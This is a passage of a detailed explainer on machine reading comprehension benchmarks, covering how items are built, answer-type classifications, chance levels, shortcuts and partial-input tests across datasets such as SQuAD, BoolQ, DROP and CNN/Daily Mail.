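# Machine Reading Comprehension Benchmarks: Answer Types, Dataset Construction and What the Scores Measure

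## What a reading comprehension benchmark consists of

A machine reading comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of questions about texts, with a list of accepted answers and a rule for marking. A computer model receives a text and a question about it and returns an answer, and the marking rule converts its answers to all the questions into a score. The format comes from reading tests for schoolchildren. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, adopted it at the end of the 1990s to compare programs, and developers of large language models still run such tests on new models.

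A single test unit is usually called an item. In *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021) surveyed 60 English datasets and included only those whose items have a passage, a question and an answer. The gold answer is the answer stored with the item, which the benchmark's builders accept as correct. Multiple-choice items also include a list of options.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) open *SQuAD*, the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with a short item. The passage is a Wikipedia paragraph on weather that defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", lists its main forms, such as rain, snow and hail, and explains that small droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals inside a cloud. The question is "What causes precipitation to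 fall?" and the gold answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues describe the intended reasoning as finding the phrase about falling under gravity, then working out that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, write the task as a function,

A = F(C, Q),

where C is the passage (C for context), Q the question and A the answer. A model has to learn F. With multiple-choice items the list of options becomes a third input. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, put the same thing in terms of probability: the model estimates p(a|c,q), the probability that a is the answer given passage c and question q.

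Both formulas specify the input and the output, but not how a program gets from one to the other. A program that ignores C and returns "gravity" whenever a question contains "causes" and "fall" gets the precipitation item right. Nobody could tell it from a program that had used the paragraph by looking at that item alone. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, complained that no one had systematically defined reading comprehension. They still defended question answering as a way of testing it, and saw its main pitfall in surface cues that let a model "shortcut the intended reasoning process". Without an agreed definition, a benchmark measures whatever it takes to get its items right, and that depends on how people made them.

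### Four choices behind an item

A benchmark's builder must decide which passages to use, whose questions to ask, what form the answers should take and how to score them. Changing any of these makes the precipitation item a different test.

Most adults know that gravity makes rain fall, so they hardly need the Wikipedia paragraph to answer the question. If the passage were instead a children's story in which rain falls because a giant shakes the clouds, the gold answer to the same question would be "the giant", and a reader who skipped the story would get it wrong. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) used fictional stories because the answer can then typically come only from the story.

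The person who wrote the precipitation question could see the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid online crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in it, and reminded them to avoid the paragraph's own wording. Even so, "precipitation" and a form of "fall" appear in both the question and the sentence containing the answer, so a model can find that sentence by matching those words. Someone who was just curious would more likely type "why does it rain" into a search engine, without having seen any paragraph. A fair answer would have to mention condensation as well as gravity, so the one-word gold answer would not be enough.

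The answer format determines how many wrong answers are possible. A yes/no question, such as "Does gravity make precipitation fall?", has one. A multiple-choice version with the options gravity, wind, magnetism and heat has three, and a sensible reader can rule some of them out without reading the passage. SQuAD has no options, and the model must copy a continuous stretch of words from the passage. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 such stretches, or 5,050 for 100 words. If the model may answer in its own words, the number of possible wrong answers is unlimited.

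That freedom makes answers harder to score. If the model writes "the force of gravity", a rule that demands an exact match gives it no credit and a rule that counts shared words gives it partial credit, though any teacher would accept it. *Deep Read*, a 1999 paper by Hirschman, Light and colleagues on a program that took children's reading tests, describes the same problem with a question about the name of "our national library". The gold answer was "Library of Congress", but the program could respond only with whole sentences from the story. One sentence names the library but says only that it "was built for all the people", and the next says that "it was our national library" without naming it.

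Hirschman and colleagues tried three rules on this case:

- Counting content words, the sentence with the name covers 100% of the gold answer, and 29% of its own words are matches. For the other sentence the figures are 50% and 17%.
- An automatic rule that accepts whichever sentence covers most of the gold answer gives the sentence with the name full marks and the other one none.
- A human annotator, whose job was to list the sentences that best answer the question, listed neither, so every response scores zero.

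The annotator's list was empty for 11% of the test questions, so even a perfect program could not have scored above 89% under that rule.

### Accuracy, chance level, shortcuts and partial-input tests

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. The story about the Library of Congress comes with five questions, so a model that answers three correctly has an accuracy of 60% on that story.

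An accuracy score means little without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. With four options, it is 25%. With yes/no questions, it is 50%, or more if the gold answers are unbalanced. If 70 out of 100 answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. The program of Hirschman and colleagues had to pick one sentence out of a story of about 20, so guessing would have earned 4–5%. It found a right sentence 30–40% of the time, which is several times the chance level, but 40% on a balanced yes/no test would be below chance. Tests with only two possible answers also cause problems in practice. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, its developers dropped the yes/no set BoolQ from their regular tests because models usually switched back and forth between the more common answer and the rarer one.

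The 1999 program found its sentences by a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the gold answer without the reading the builders had in mind. It treated the question and each sentence of the story as unordered sets of words, and returned the sentence that shared the most words with the question. One question was "Who gave books to the new library?" The sentence that answers it, about Thomas Jefferson giving 6,457 of his books, scores one point for "books". Once the program strips word endings, "gave" and "giving" match as well, and an added label for names of persons brings another point because the question begins with "who". The procedure doesn't represent who gave what to whom, so the score could have been the same if the library had given the books to Jefferson.

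Knowing the answer beforehand is also a shortcut, because it makes the passage unnecessary. To find out how much shortcuts raise scores on a given benchmark, researchers use partial-input tests, in which they withhold the passage, the question or the options and run the model again. The question about what makes precipitation fall is still easy without its paragraph. Another question on the same paragraph asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and few people would come up with the gold answer, "graupel", without reading the paragraph.

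Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, express the result of such tests as the share of above-chance performance that survives,

R = 100 × (s_partial − c) / (s_full − c),

where s_full is the score on the complete input, s_partial the score on the reduced one and c the chance level. Say a model scores 85% on four-option items and 55% when the passage is missing. Then R is 100 × (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 50. Simply dividing 55 by 85 would give about 65% and count lucky guesses as surviving skill. A high R means that the answers were within reach without the missing part. It does not follow that the model made no use of the passage when it had one.

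### From school exercises to a million items

Programs answered questions about stories before there was a common test for them. Liu and colleagues trace the field back to QUALM, which Lehnert proposed in the 1970s, and report that researchers neglected the subject through the 1980s and 1990s. Hirschman and colleagues returned to it using a set of remedial reading exercises they bought for grades 3 to 6, which consisted of simulated news stories with who, what, when, where and why questions. They called such exercises "found" test material because the tests, scoring methods and human performance figures already existed.

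| Year and set | Passages | Who wrote the questions | Answer | Questions, by the count of Rajpurkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, school exercises | Simulated news stories | Educational publisher | A few words | 600 |
| 2013, MCTest | Short fictional stories | Crowdworkers | One of four options | 2,640 |
| 2015, CNN/Daily Mail | News articles | A program, working from summaries | A name for a blank | 1.4 million |
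| 2016, SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers | Words copied from the passage | 107,785 |

The growth had to do with machine learning, since a model that learns F from examples needs many triples of passage, question and answer. Hermann and colleagues noted in 2015 that existing collections held only hundreds of triples, enough for testing but hardly enough for training, so they generated items automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues objected that such items lack the character of real reading comprehension questions, and paid people to write theirs. Dzendzik and colleagues list several crowdsourced datasets of similar size that followed, including HotpotQA with 113,000 questions and CoQA with 127,000.

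### Trained models and prompted models

In those years developers usually trained a model on each benchmark separately. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for instance, put 80% of their articles into a training set and kept 10% each for development and the final test. The test questions are new to the model, but they come from the same pool of workers as the training questions, written under the same instructions and about the same sort of article. Any habit in how these workers wrote therefore appears in both the training and test sets, and training rewards the model for exploiting it, even if it has nothing to do with reading.

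A clear example comes from natural language inference, a related task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentences from the MNLI dataset. It reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. The strongest clues are words such as "not", "no" and "never", which tend to appear in contradictions.

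A general language model arrives at the benchmark differently. Its developers have trained it to predict text over an enormous and mixed body of writing, and to test it they put the passage and the question into its input, the prompt, and read the answer off its output. Sometimes a few solved items go in front: *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists five for DROP, one of its reading comprehension tests. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, gave their eight models none. Either way the model's parameters stay as they are, so it gets no practice on the benchmark's own training set at this stage. (It may have had some earlier. The developers of Olmo 3, for one, mixed question-and-answer data into a later stage of training.)

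Such a model does have knowledge from its training text. Olmo 3's ran to almost six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. Wu and colleagues therefore also put every question to their models without the passage, and discarded the items that a model answered correctly that way. *SCOP* (2025), a test assembled from existing reading questions, applied a similar filter with two strong models of the time, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, and discarded 33,827 of 37,023 questions. That figure is probably too high, because *SCOP* had merged answers that were stretches of text into yes/no questions, and a model that says yes out of habit would appear to know those answers.

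BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, provides better evidence that models can answer from knowledge instead of reading the passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models its yes/no questions without any evidence passage, and the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the wording of the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the wording probably didn't reveal the answers. The most likely explanation is that the models used biomedical knowledge.

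Prompted models can exploit habits of wording as well as knowledge, even without any training on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested eight prompted models on new sentence pairs that none of them could have seen, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known cues. With all the nouns removed, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%).

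Prompting also requires a choice about how to present each item to the model. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes two ways of handling multiple choice. One can show the options with their labels and see which label the model predicts, or insert the text of each option separately after the question and compare the scores the model gives them. *OLMES* calls benchmark scores reported without such details "generally uninterpretable". The results in *Olmo 3* support this. On CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it had to write its answers and 95.8 on a multiple-choice version. Guessing can explain part of the difference, but hardly 83 points, and a model that picks the right option that often has taken in the passages. More likely, it wrote its answers in a form the scoring rule did not accept. Switching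 from written answers to multiple choice raised Olmo 3 32B's score on SQuAD only from 94.5 to 98.2.

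## Classifying benchmarks by the type of answer

Gemma 3's two results on CoQA were 83 points apart, and the form of the answer differed between them. Surveys usually sort benchmarks by the form of the answer, though they disagree about how many forms there are. The shortest list has three: multiple choice; cloze, where the model restores a word or phrase missing from a sentence; and open questions, which have neither options nor a blank.

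Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2020), in *Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe the early benchmarks in nearly the same terms, but their third category covers only questions answered by a span, a continuous stretch of the passage. Liu and colleagues divide open questions into those answered by a span and those with free-form answers, which a model composes in its own words. Researchers still use the resulting four categories. For example, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) use them to sort earlier datasets in *MORABLES*, a benchmark on the morals of fables.

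### Where the lists disagree

Liu and colleagues define each type formally, but the definitions overlap. A span answer must be a continuous run of tokens from the passage. A free answer may or may not come from the passage, so every span answer also meets the definition of a free one. The two types differ in what a model is allowed to return, which can't be determined from the gold answer alone. Dzendzik and colleagues give an example from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about the plots of books and films. The question is what the students are doing when two characters drive up. The gold answer is "Protesting", and the passage mentions "protesting students". A model could copy the word from the passage, but the dataset doesn't record its position and the model may write anything, so Dzendzik and colleagues classify NarrativeQA as free-form.

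Liu and colleagues' definition of cloze does not fit their own example. They write it as A = F(C − {A}), which means that someone removes the answer A from the passage C and the model puts it back. In their example, from CNN/Daily Mail, the blank is in a separate sentence about a producer who will not press charges, and the missing name is still in the news article. A model can find the name by searching the article, which might not work if the name had been removed from the passage itself.

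Dzendzik and colleagues use five answer types: cloze, multiple choice, yes/no, span and free-form. They put conversations and datasets of mixed type into two further groups. They call a question cloze if it has a gap that the answer fills to make a grammatical sentence, even when the question comes with options. This rule is hard to apply to a whole dataset. Liu and colleagues quote an item from RACE, a collection of school English exams, that begins "Dealing with used tissues properly is important because" and offers four ways to finish the sentence. Under Dzendzik and colleagues' rule this is a cloze item, but they classify RACE as multiple choice, presumably because so many of its other items are ordinary questions (the most common opening word in RACE questions is "what").

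*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) treats cloze as a form of question. Given the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879", one can ask "When was Einstein born?" or write "Einstein was born in ____". Either way, the model could copy "1879" from the passage, pick it from a list or generate it, so the form of the question and the form of the answer are separate choices. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) also separates them, and lists cloze beside ordinary questions and search queries.

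Two datasets that don't fit neatly into a single list are easy to describe this way. The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from a story and offers ten candidates, so it is a cloze question with options. *ReCoRD* (2018), a test of commonsense reasoning over news articles, also has a blank in every question, but the model fills it with a span from the article. Dzendzik and colleagues list both as cloze, but they report human performance on the Children's Book Test as a plain percentage and on ReCoRD as an F1 score, the word-overlap measure usually used for span answers.

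In *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) reviewed 57 tasks and found that 29 fitted more than one of the four usual answer types. One of their examples is a question from Who-did-What, a dataset built on news stories. It is cloze because a footballer's name is left blank, multiple choice because two names are given as options, and span because both names occur in the passage.

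Their remedy is to record four attributes for every task:

- whether the material is text only or includes images
- whether the question is an ordinary one, a cloze sentence or a string of keywords
- whether the item has options
- whether the answer is a span or free-form

That makes 24 possible combinations. By their percentages, 51 of the 57 tasks use text only, 27 have options and 17 have span answers.

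Classifying datasets by four attributes still takes judgment, and Zeng and colleagues are sometimes inconsistent. They describe BookTest, a larger relative of the Children's Book Test, as having span answers, but list it in their table as free-form. The table also lists Who-did-What as a task without options, although the example they print has two options.

Surveys also classify the same dataset differently. Marcuzzo and colleagues classify MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with human-written answers, as a span dataset, while Dzendzik and colleagues classify it as free-form. Rogers and colleagues classify LAMBADA, where the model supplies the missing last word of a text, as cloze, while Dzendzik and colleagues classify it as free-form too. A general claim such as "models do worse on free-form benchmarks than on span benchmarks" may therefore depend on which survey's classification one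 uses.

### What the answer type determines

To interpret a score, it helps more to know which answers a model could have given than what the answer type is called. The table shows the possible answers for each type, along with the usual metric and the questions that the type rules out.

| Answer type | Example | Possible outputs | Chance level | Usual metric | What it cannot ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
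| Word for a blank, no options | LAMBADA | Any word | Close to 0 | Accuracy | Questions that need an explanation |
| Word for a blank, with options | Children's Book Test | 10 words | 10% | Accuracy | The same |
| Option | RACE | 4 options | 25% | Accuracy | Whether a model can come up with the answer without seeing it |
| Yes or no | BoolQ | 2 | 50%, or about 62% for always answering "yes" | Accuracy | Who, when, where, why, how many |
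| Span | SQuAD | n(n+1)/2 stretches of an n-word passage | Close to 0 for a blind pick | Exact match and F1 | Anything the passage does not state in one stretch |
| Free form | NarrativeQA | Unlimited | Close to 0 | Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L, or human judges | Nothing in principle, but many answers are hard to score |

Liu and colleagues judge cloze benchmarks to be the easiest to build and score but the furthest from practical use, while free-form answers are the closest to practical use and the hardest to score. Span benchmarks fall in between, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for the amount of research on them.

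The chance level for multiple choice varies more than the table suggests. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) lists nine multiple-choice datasets with two to eight options, so random guessing scores between 12.5% and 50%. A score of 60% is 20% of the way from chance to perfect on the two-option tests and 54% of the way on the eight-option test.

Rogers and colleagues compare span questions to multiple-choice questions in which every stretch of the passage is an option, though most of these options would make no sense to a person. A passage of 120 words has 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 spans. A system that considers only spans of up to 15 words has 1,695 options (120 of one word, 119 of two words, and so on down to 106 of fifteen words). This limit excludes few correct answers on SQuAD, where answers average three tokens according to Khashabi and colleagues.

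A random pick from the shorter list would be right about once in 1,700 tries, but a guesser who uses the question to narrow the options does much better. If the question begins with "who" and the passage names five people, picking one of the names at random gives a 20% chance of being right. The chance level for a span question therefore depends on how many spans in the passage are of the type the question asks for. Because that number varies between questions, a span benchmark has no single chance level to subtract from its scores.

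Some questions narrow the answer to two options. One example is "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" from DROP, a set of 96,567 questions that call for operations such as counting, sorting or subtracting. The gold answer, "Castile", is a span, but someone who guesses from the question alone will be right half the time. BiDAF, an older span-copying model used as a baseline, answered "Aragon", which is not one of the two options. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) classified 18.2% of the DROP questions they analysed as comparisons of this kind.

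### DROP and its mixed answers

DROP is also the clearest case of a benchmark with several answer types. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) gives an example with four questions about one census passage. The passage lists 218,590 people and 79,667 households, with 22.5% of the people German, 13.1% Irish and 9.8% Italian.

- Which group is larger, German or Irish? The answer is one span, "German".
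- Which ancestral groups are at least 10%? The answer is two spans, "German" and "Irish", with other words between them in the passage.
- How many more people are there than households? The answer is 138,923.
- How many percent were not German? The answer is 77.5.

Neither number is in the passage. A model that can only copy a single span gets the last three questions wrong however well it has read. Numbers make up 66.1% of the answers in DROP's training set by an automatic count, and dates another 1.5%. (Some of the numbers do occur in the passage.)

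When DROP was released, the best existing system reached an F1 of 32.7%, compared with 96.4% for human experts. Dua and colleagues built a model that could also count, add and subtract, and it reached 47.0%. At least part of the original gap was therefore due to answers that span-copying models could not produce, rather than to poor reading. By 2020 the best published score was 89.1%, according to Khashabi and colleagues.

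Mixed answers also need a different scoring rule. With ordinary F1, a model that writes "12 yards" when the gold answer is "15 yards" gets half credit because "yards" matches. Dua and colleagues set the score to zero whenever the numbers differ. Dzendzik and colleagues classify DROP as mixed, while Khashabi and colleagues group it with the free-form datasets, where a model can write any number.

### Yes/no questions and the majority answer

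*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee et al., 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph in which an annotator found the answer. "Yes" is correct for 62.31% of the training questions, so scores should be compared with the roughly 62% that always answering "yes" would achieve, rather than with 50%. Guessing from a question's topic or type would not improve on this, because "yes" was the more common answer for every topic and type that Clark and colleagues examined.

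How good a result looks depends heavily on the baseline. The best model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ alone scored 69.6%, which is 39% of the way from a 50% baseline to a perfect score, but only 19% of the way from a baseline of 62.31%. Their best model overall, which was first trained on natural language inference, scored 80.4%, or 48% of the way from the higher baseline.

BoolQ scores also have a practical ceiling. Three of BoolQ's creators answered 110 of the questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators' answers matched theirs in 90% of cases. Of the eleven mismatches, five were clear annotator errors and six were ambiguous or debatable. If the gold answers are wrong or arguable that often, a careful reader would lose points for reading correctly, and the benchmark's useful range is roughly 62% to 90%. Khashabi and colleagues give 91.0% as the best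 published score in 2020, so there was little room for improvement even then.

Other datasets are more lopsided. Clark and colleagues found that the answer is "yes" for 80% of the yes/no questions in QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, and for 80% of those they could identify in MS MARCO.

Yes/no questions also appear in some multiple-choice benchmarks, where they cause trouble for a different reason. *MCScript* (2018), a set of questions about everyday activities, reports that all of its baseline models did rather badly on them. These models compared each option with the text, but for most of the yes/no questions the options were just "yes" and "no", which contain nothing to compare.

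### Converting one type into another

Khashabi and colleagues call the boundaries between answer types artificial. To test this, they trained a single model, UnifiedQA, on span, free-form, multiple-choice and yes/no questions together. They turned every item into plain text, with the question first, then any options, then the passage, and the model's output was also plain text. One MCTest item pairs the question "Who was Billy?" with four descriptions. The correct output was "The big kid" rather than a letter, and the scoring program chose the option closest in wording to the model's output. No label indicated the answer type, so the model had to infer it from the input.

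UnifiedQA was trained on eight datasets and did about as well on them as separate models that each specialised in one. On 12 test sets it had not trained on, it averaged 60.7, compared with 45.8 for the best model trained on only one answer type.

Some of that advantage probably comes from reading practice that carries over between answer types. In a pilot study with a much smaller model, adding SQuAD to training on RACE raised the score on MCTest from 62.5 to 69.4, although SQuAD has no answer options. But the averages also include failures that have little to do with reading. The version trained only on yes/no questions scored 0.6 on NewsQA, where the answers are spans, and the version trained only on multiple-choice questions scored 2.6 on a yes/no set.

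Leaving a single dataset out of the training mix could have the same effect. Without BoolQ, the model's score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Random "yes" and "no" answers would have scored about 50, so the model must have been writing something else most of the time, probably phrases from the passage. Leaving out MCTest did not lower the score on MCTest (95.0 with it, 95.6 without), since the mix still contained other multiple-choice datasets. So the boundaries between answer types are artificial as far as reading goes, but a model trained this way must see a type of answer in training before it can produce it.

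Converting the test instead of the training data raises other problems. Rogers and colleagues note that any item becomes free-form if the model has to generate the answer instead of selecting it, although a question like "Which of these statements is true?" makes no sense without the options. To convert a free-form item to multiple choice, someone has to write plausible wrong options.

Marcuzzo and colleagues converted their multiple-choice benchmark of 709 fables, each with five possible morals, into 3,545 true/false statements, one per moral. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the question was put. Marcuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, which seems fair, but the two tasks are not quite equivalent. A model can consistently choose one moral as the best of the five while finding none of them exactly right. The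 conversion also changes the baseline score, because only one statement in five is true. A model that always answers "false" is right 80% of the time, whereas guessing on the original items scores 20%.

### A format is not a skill

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) go further than UnifiedQA in looking past the answer type. In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, they argue that question answering itself is only a way of posing problems. "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" have almost nothing in common except that both are questions, and a system that can answer one may be unable to answer the other.

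Gardner and colleagues suggest testing whether a dataset's questions matter by replacing each one with a number and seeing whether the task changes. In WikiReading, a program reads a Wikipedia article and fills in a property of its subject. One item pairs an article about a seventeenth-century courtier with the query "sex or gender", and the answer is "female". If every such query became "17", a model with enough training examples would learn what 17 stands for and do just as well. Gardner and colleagues would call this slot filling, even if the queries were rewritten as full questions. The replacement would not work for SQuAD or DROP, because nearly every question would need its own number, and a new number would not indicate what to look for.

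Rogers and colleagues object to treating span answering as one problem, because datasets with span answers can differ greatly in what they demand. Questions within a single dataset can also require very different inferences. All BoolQ questions are answered "yes" or "no", but when Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of them by the inference required, the passage simply asserted or denied what the question asked in only 38.7%. In 11.8% it gave an example or a counterexample. In 6.6% the reader has to notice that the passage leaves something out. One question asks whether Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team, and the passage mentions only that she competed at the trials. The answer is no, because a passage about her skating would have mentioned a place on the team.

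Liu and colleagues rank answer types by how well they test understanding, with free-form answers at the top. They based the ranking on their judgement rather than on measurements, and results on BoolQ count against it. By early 2019, as Dua and colleagues noted, systems had already matched human performance on SQuAD, where a model must choose among thousands of spans. That same year, the best model on BoolQ was still about ten points behind people, although it had only two answers to choose from.

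Clark and colleagues suspect that BoolQ is difficult because of when people ask yes/no questions. Someone who wants a simple fact will ask "When was Obama born?" and hardly ever "Was Obama born in 1962?", so yes/no questions tend to be about more complicated matters. If this is right, much of BoolQ's difficulty comes from the people who asked the questions, and yes/no questions that crowdworkers wrote on request might have been far easier.

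The answer type limits what a benchmark can test. Rogers and colleagues point out that it is hardly possible to write a span question about what an author intended, how to interpret the facts in a text, or what those facts imply but the text doesn't state. Multiple-choice questions can cover all of these, as long as someone writes wrong options that are not too easy to rule out.

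## Cloze benchmarks: deleting a word and asking for it back

To make a cloze item, the builder deletes a word from a text and uses it as the gold answer, so nobody has to write a question. Wilson Taylor introduced this procedure in 1953 to grade texts rather than readers. The more of the missing words people could restore, the more readable he judged the text to be. He deleted the words at random. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's *“Cloze Procedure”*, complains that users of flashcard software now speak of cloze deletions even when they have chosen the words themselves.

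Language teachers later used the procedure to test readers, and researchers disagree about what such tests measure. McKamey (2014) reports in *Getting Closure on Cloze* that some researchers believe deleting every nth word mostly tests knowledge of single sentences. In *Cloze method*, Chapelle and Abraham (1990) compared cloze tests made in four different ways and presumed that the tests would measure different language traits.

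The SQuAD paragraph on precipitation shows why it matters which word is deleted. Anyone who knows English grammar can restore "of" in "product of the condensation". Knowing which words habitually go together (collocation) is enough to restore "water" in "atmospheric water vapor". Hardly anyone could restore "graupel" in the list of forms of precipitation from the rest of the paragraph. None of these blanks tests whether a reader has followed the explanation of how rain forms.

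### Building CNN/Daily Mail

Hermann and colleagues deleted only names, and they took them from a summary of the text instead of the text itself. Both news websites they used, CNN and the Daily Mail, print a few bullet points with each article that sum it up in new words. The item about the producer who will not press charges, for instance, comes from an article about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson and a bullet point that names the producer, Oisin Tymon. Hermann and colleagues turned such pairs into items by program:

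1. Replace one named entity in the bullet point, here Oisin Tymon, with X.
2. Run a coreference system, a program that works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson".
3. Replace every entity in the article and the bullet point with a marker. Clarkson becomes ent212, the BBC ent381 and Tymon ent193.
4. Shuffle the markers each time a model loads the item, so that ent193 stands for Tymon on one occasion and for someone else on the next.

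The model has to answer with the marker for Tymon. An average CNN article has about 760 tokens and 26 entities to choose from.

The last two steps deal with headlines like "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A simple language model that predicts each word from the few before it would answer "cancer" without the article if it had been trained on enough Daily Mail text. It would do the same for a headline about fish oils and prostate X. Replacing "cancer" with a different marker each time prevents the model from learning these word patterns, and knowing who Clarkson is doesn't help either. Hermann and colleagues concluded that a model could now answer only by using the article, so that scores "truly" measured reading comprehension.

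But a model can use an article without understanding much of it. The most frequent entity in the article is the right answer for 30.5% of the items in CNN's validation set, whereas a random pick among 26 entities would be right about 4% of the time. Picking the most frequent entity that the bullet point doesn't already mention is right 36.6% of the time.

A method based on word distance does better still. It aligns the bullet point with the article so that X falls on one of the entities, measures how far each word of the bullet point is from the nearest matching word in the article, and adds up the distances. It then picks the entity with the smallest total. This method scored 50.9% on the CNN test set, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network that Hermann and colleagues built. In one example, the bullet point says that Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown, and the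 article calls him good friends with Scooter Brown, "manager for Carly Rae Jepson", so aligning the shared words is enough to identify X as Jepson.

### Eight features and a hand count

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, set out to learn how much understanding the items require. They first built a classifier that describes each entity by eight hand-made features and learns to rank the right one highest. The features are:

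- whether the entity occurs in the article
- whether it occurs in the question
- how often it occurs in the article
- where it first occurs
- whether the one or two words next to it match those next to the blank
- how far it is from the question's words, on average
- whether it shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question
- whether it has the same grammatical relation to some word as the blank has

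This classifier scored 67.9% on CNN, more than any of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks. Matching the neighbouring words was the feature that contributed most. Removing it lowered accuracy on the development set from 67.1% to 60.5%, while removing only the frequency count lowered it to 63.7%. Removing any other single feature lowered it by less than two points.

Chen and colleagues then simplified an earlier network, the Attentive Reader, which compares the question with each word of the article in context and gives the closest matches the most weight. Their version scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail. They also sorted 100 items from the CNN development set by hand, according to what it takes to find the answer.

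| What the item requires | Items | Classifier correct | Neural model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank exactly | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Inferring the answer from a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of a coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |
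| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Hermann and colleagues wrote that most questions required information from several sentences, but Chen and colleagues found only two such questions in a sample of 100. A model that could not combine information from different sentences would therefore lose about two points. The neural model outperforms the classifier mainly because it recognises paraphrases better.

The table also implies a ceiling of about 79–81%. A perfect reader would get all 75 sound items right, plus a few of the other 25 by luck. The neural model got 4 of those 25 and the classifier got 6. On the sound items, the neural model got 70 out of 75, or 93%. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised the test score to 77.6%, so there was little left to gain about a year after the dataset came out.

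This estimate is rough, because 25 bad items in a sample of 100 are compatible with a rate of about 17% to 34% in the whole dataset. It also depends on what three researchers considered too hard for people. Still, a score of 95% on CNN would be suspicious, since the model would probably have learned to reproduce the mistakes of the program that made the items.

Some of those mistakes come from replacing names with markers. In one item from Hermann and colleagues, the coreference system had given Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge separate markers. The Attentive Reader chose one and was marked wrong because the gold answer was the other, although both referred to the same woman. When the coreference system is correct, the markers make the task easier because the model doesn't have to work out which names refer to the same person.

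### Questions from a second article

In *Who did What*, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) kept the names and tried to remove the shortcuts in other ways. They took the first sentence of a newswire article, deleted a person's name from it, and searched for a different article about the same events, published within two weeks, to serve as the passage. They rejected articles with sentences too similar to the question. They also deleted any description attached to the name, such as "Apple founder" in "Apple founder Steve Jobs", because it could reveal the answer.

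One question mentions a ceremony at which President Eduardo Frei of Chile will hand over his office to XXX. The options are the former dictator Augusto Pinochet, the British politician Jack Straw and Ricardo Lagos. The passage, from an article on Pinochet, refers to "Chile's president-elect, Ricardo Lagos". A reader has to infer that the president-elect will take over from Frei, which cannot be done by matching words alone. However, someone who remembers Chilean politics can answer without the passage, and hiding the names would have prevented that.

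Onishi and colleagues also filtered their questions against four simple methods: choosing the person who appears first in the passage, choosing the one who appears most often, and two ways of choosing the name to which a language model assigns the highest probability. They grouped the questions by which methods solved them, then calculated what share of each group to keep so that every method fell to about chance while as many questions as possible remained. The filtering removed 49.9% of the questions and lowered the score for choosing the most frequent person from 61% to 33%, with chance at 32%.

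People answered 84 of 100 sampled Who-did-What items correctly. The Gated-Attention Reader, a neural network that scored 74% on CNN, reached 60% at best. The raw scores understate this gap because Who-did-What has only two to five options per item, so guesses are right more often than on CNN. The model was 73% of the way from chance to a perfect score on CNN, but only 41% on Who-did-What.

Onishi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that the items need deeper analysis, but the filter probably explains part of the drops. The Gated-Attention Reader and a related model add up the evidence for every mention of a name, which favours frequent names. Onishi and colleagues deliberately removed the regularity these two models relied on, and their scores fell more than those of models that do not add up evidence this way.

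### Names, nouns, verbs and prepositions

The Children's Book Test lets researchers directly compare different kinds of deleted words. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built each question from 21 consecutive sentences in a children's book, using the first 20 as the passage and deleting a word from the last. The ten options are words from the text, normally all of the same type as the answer.

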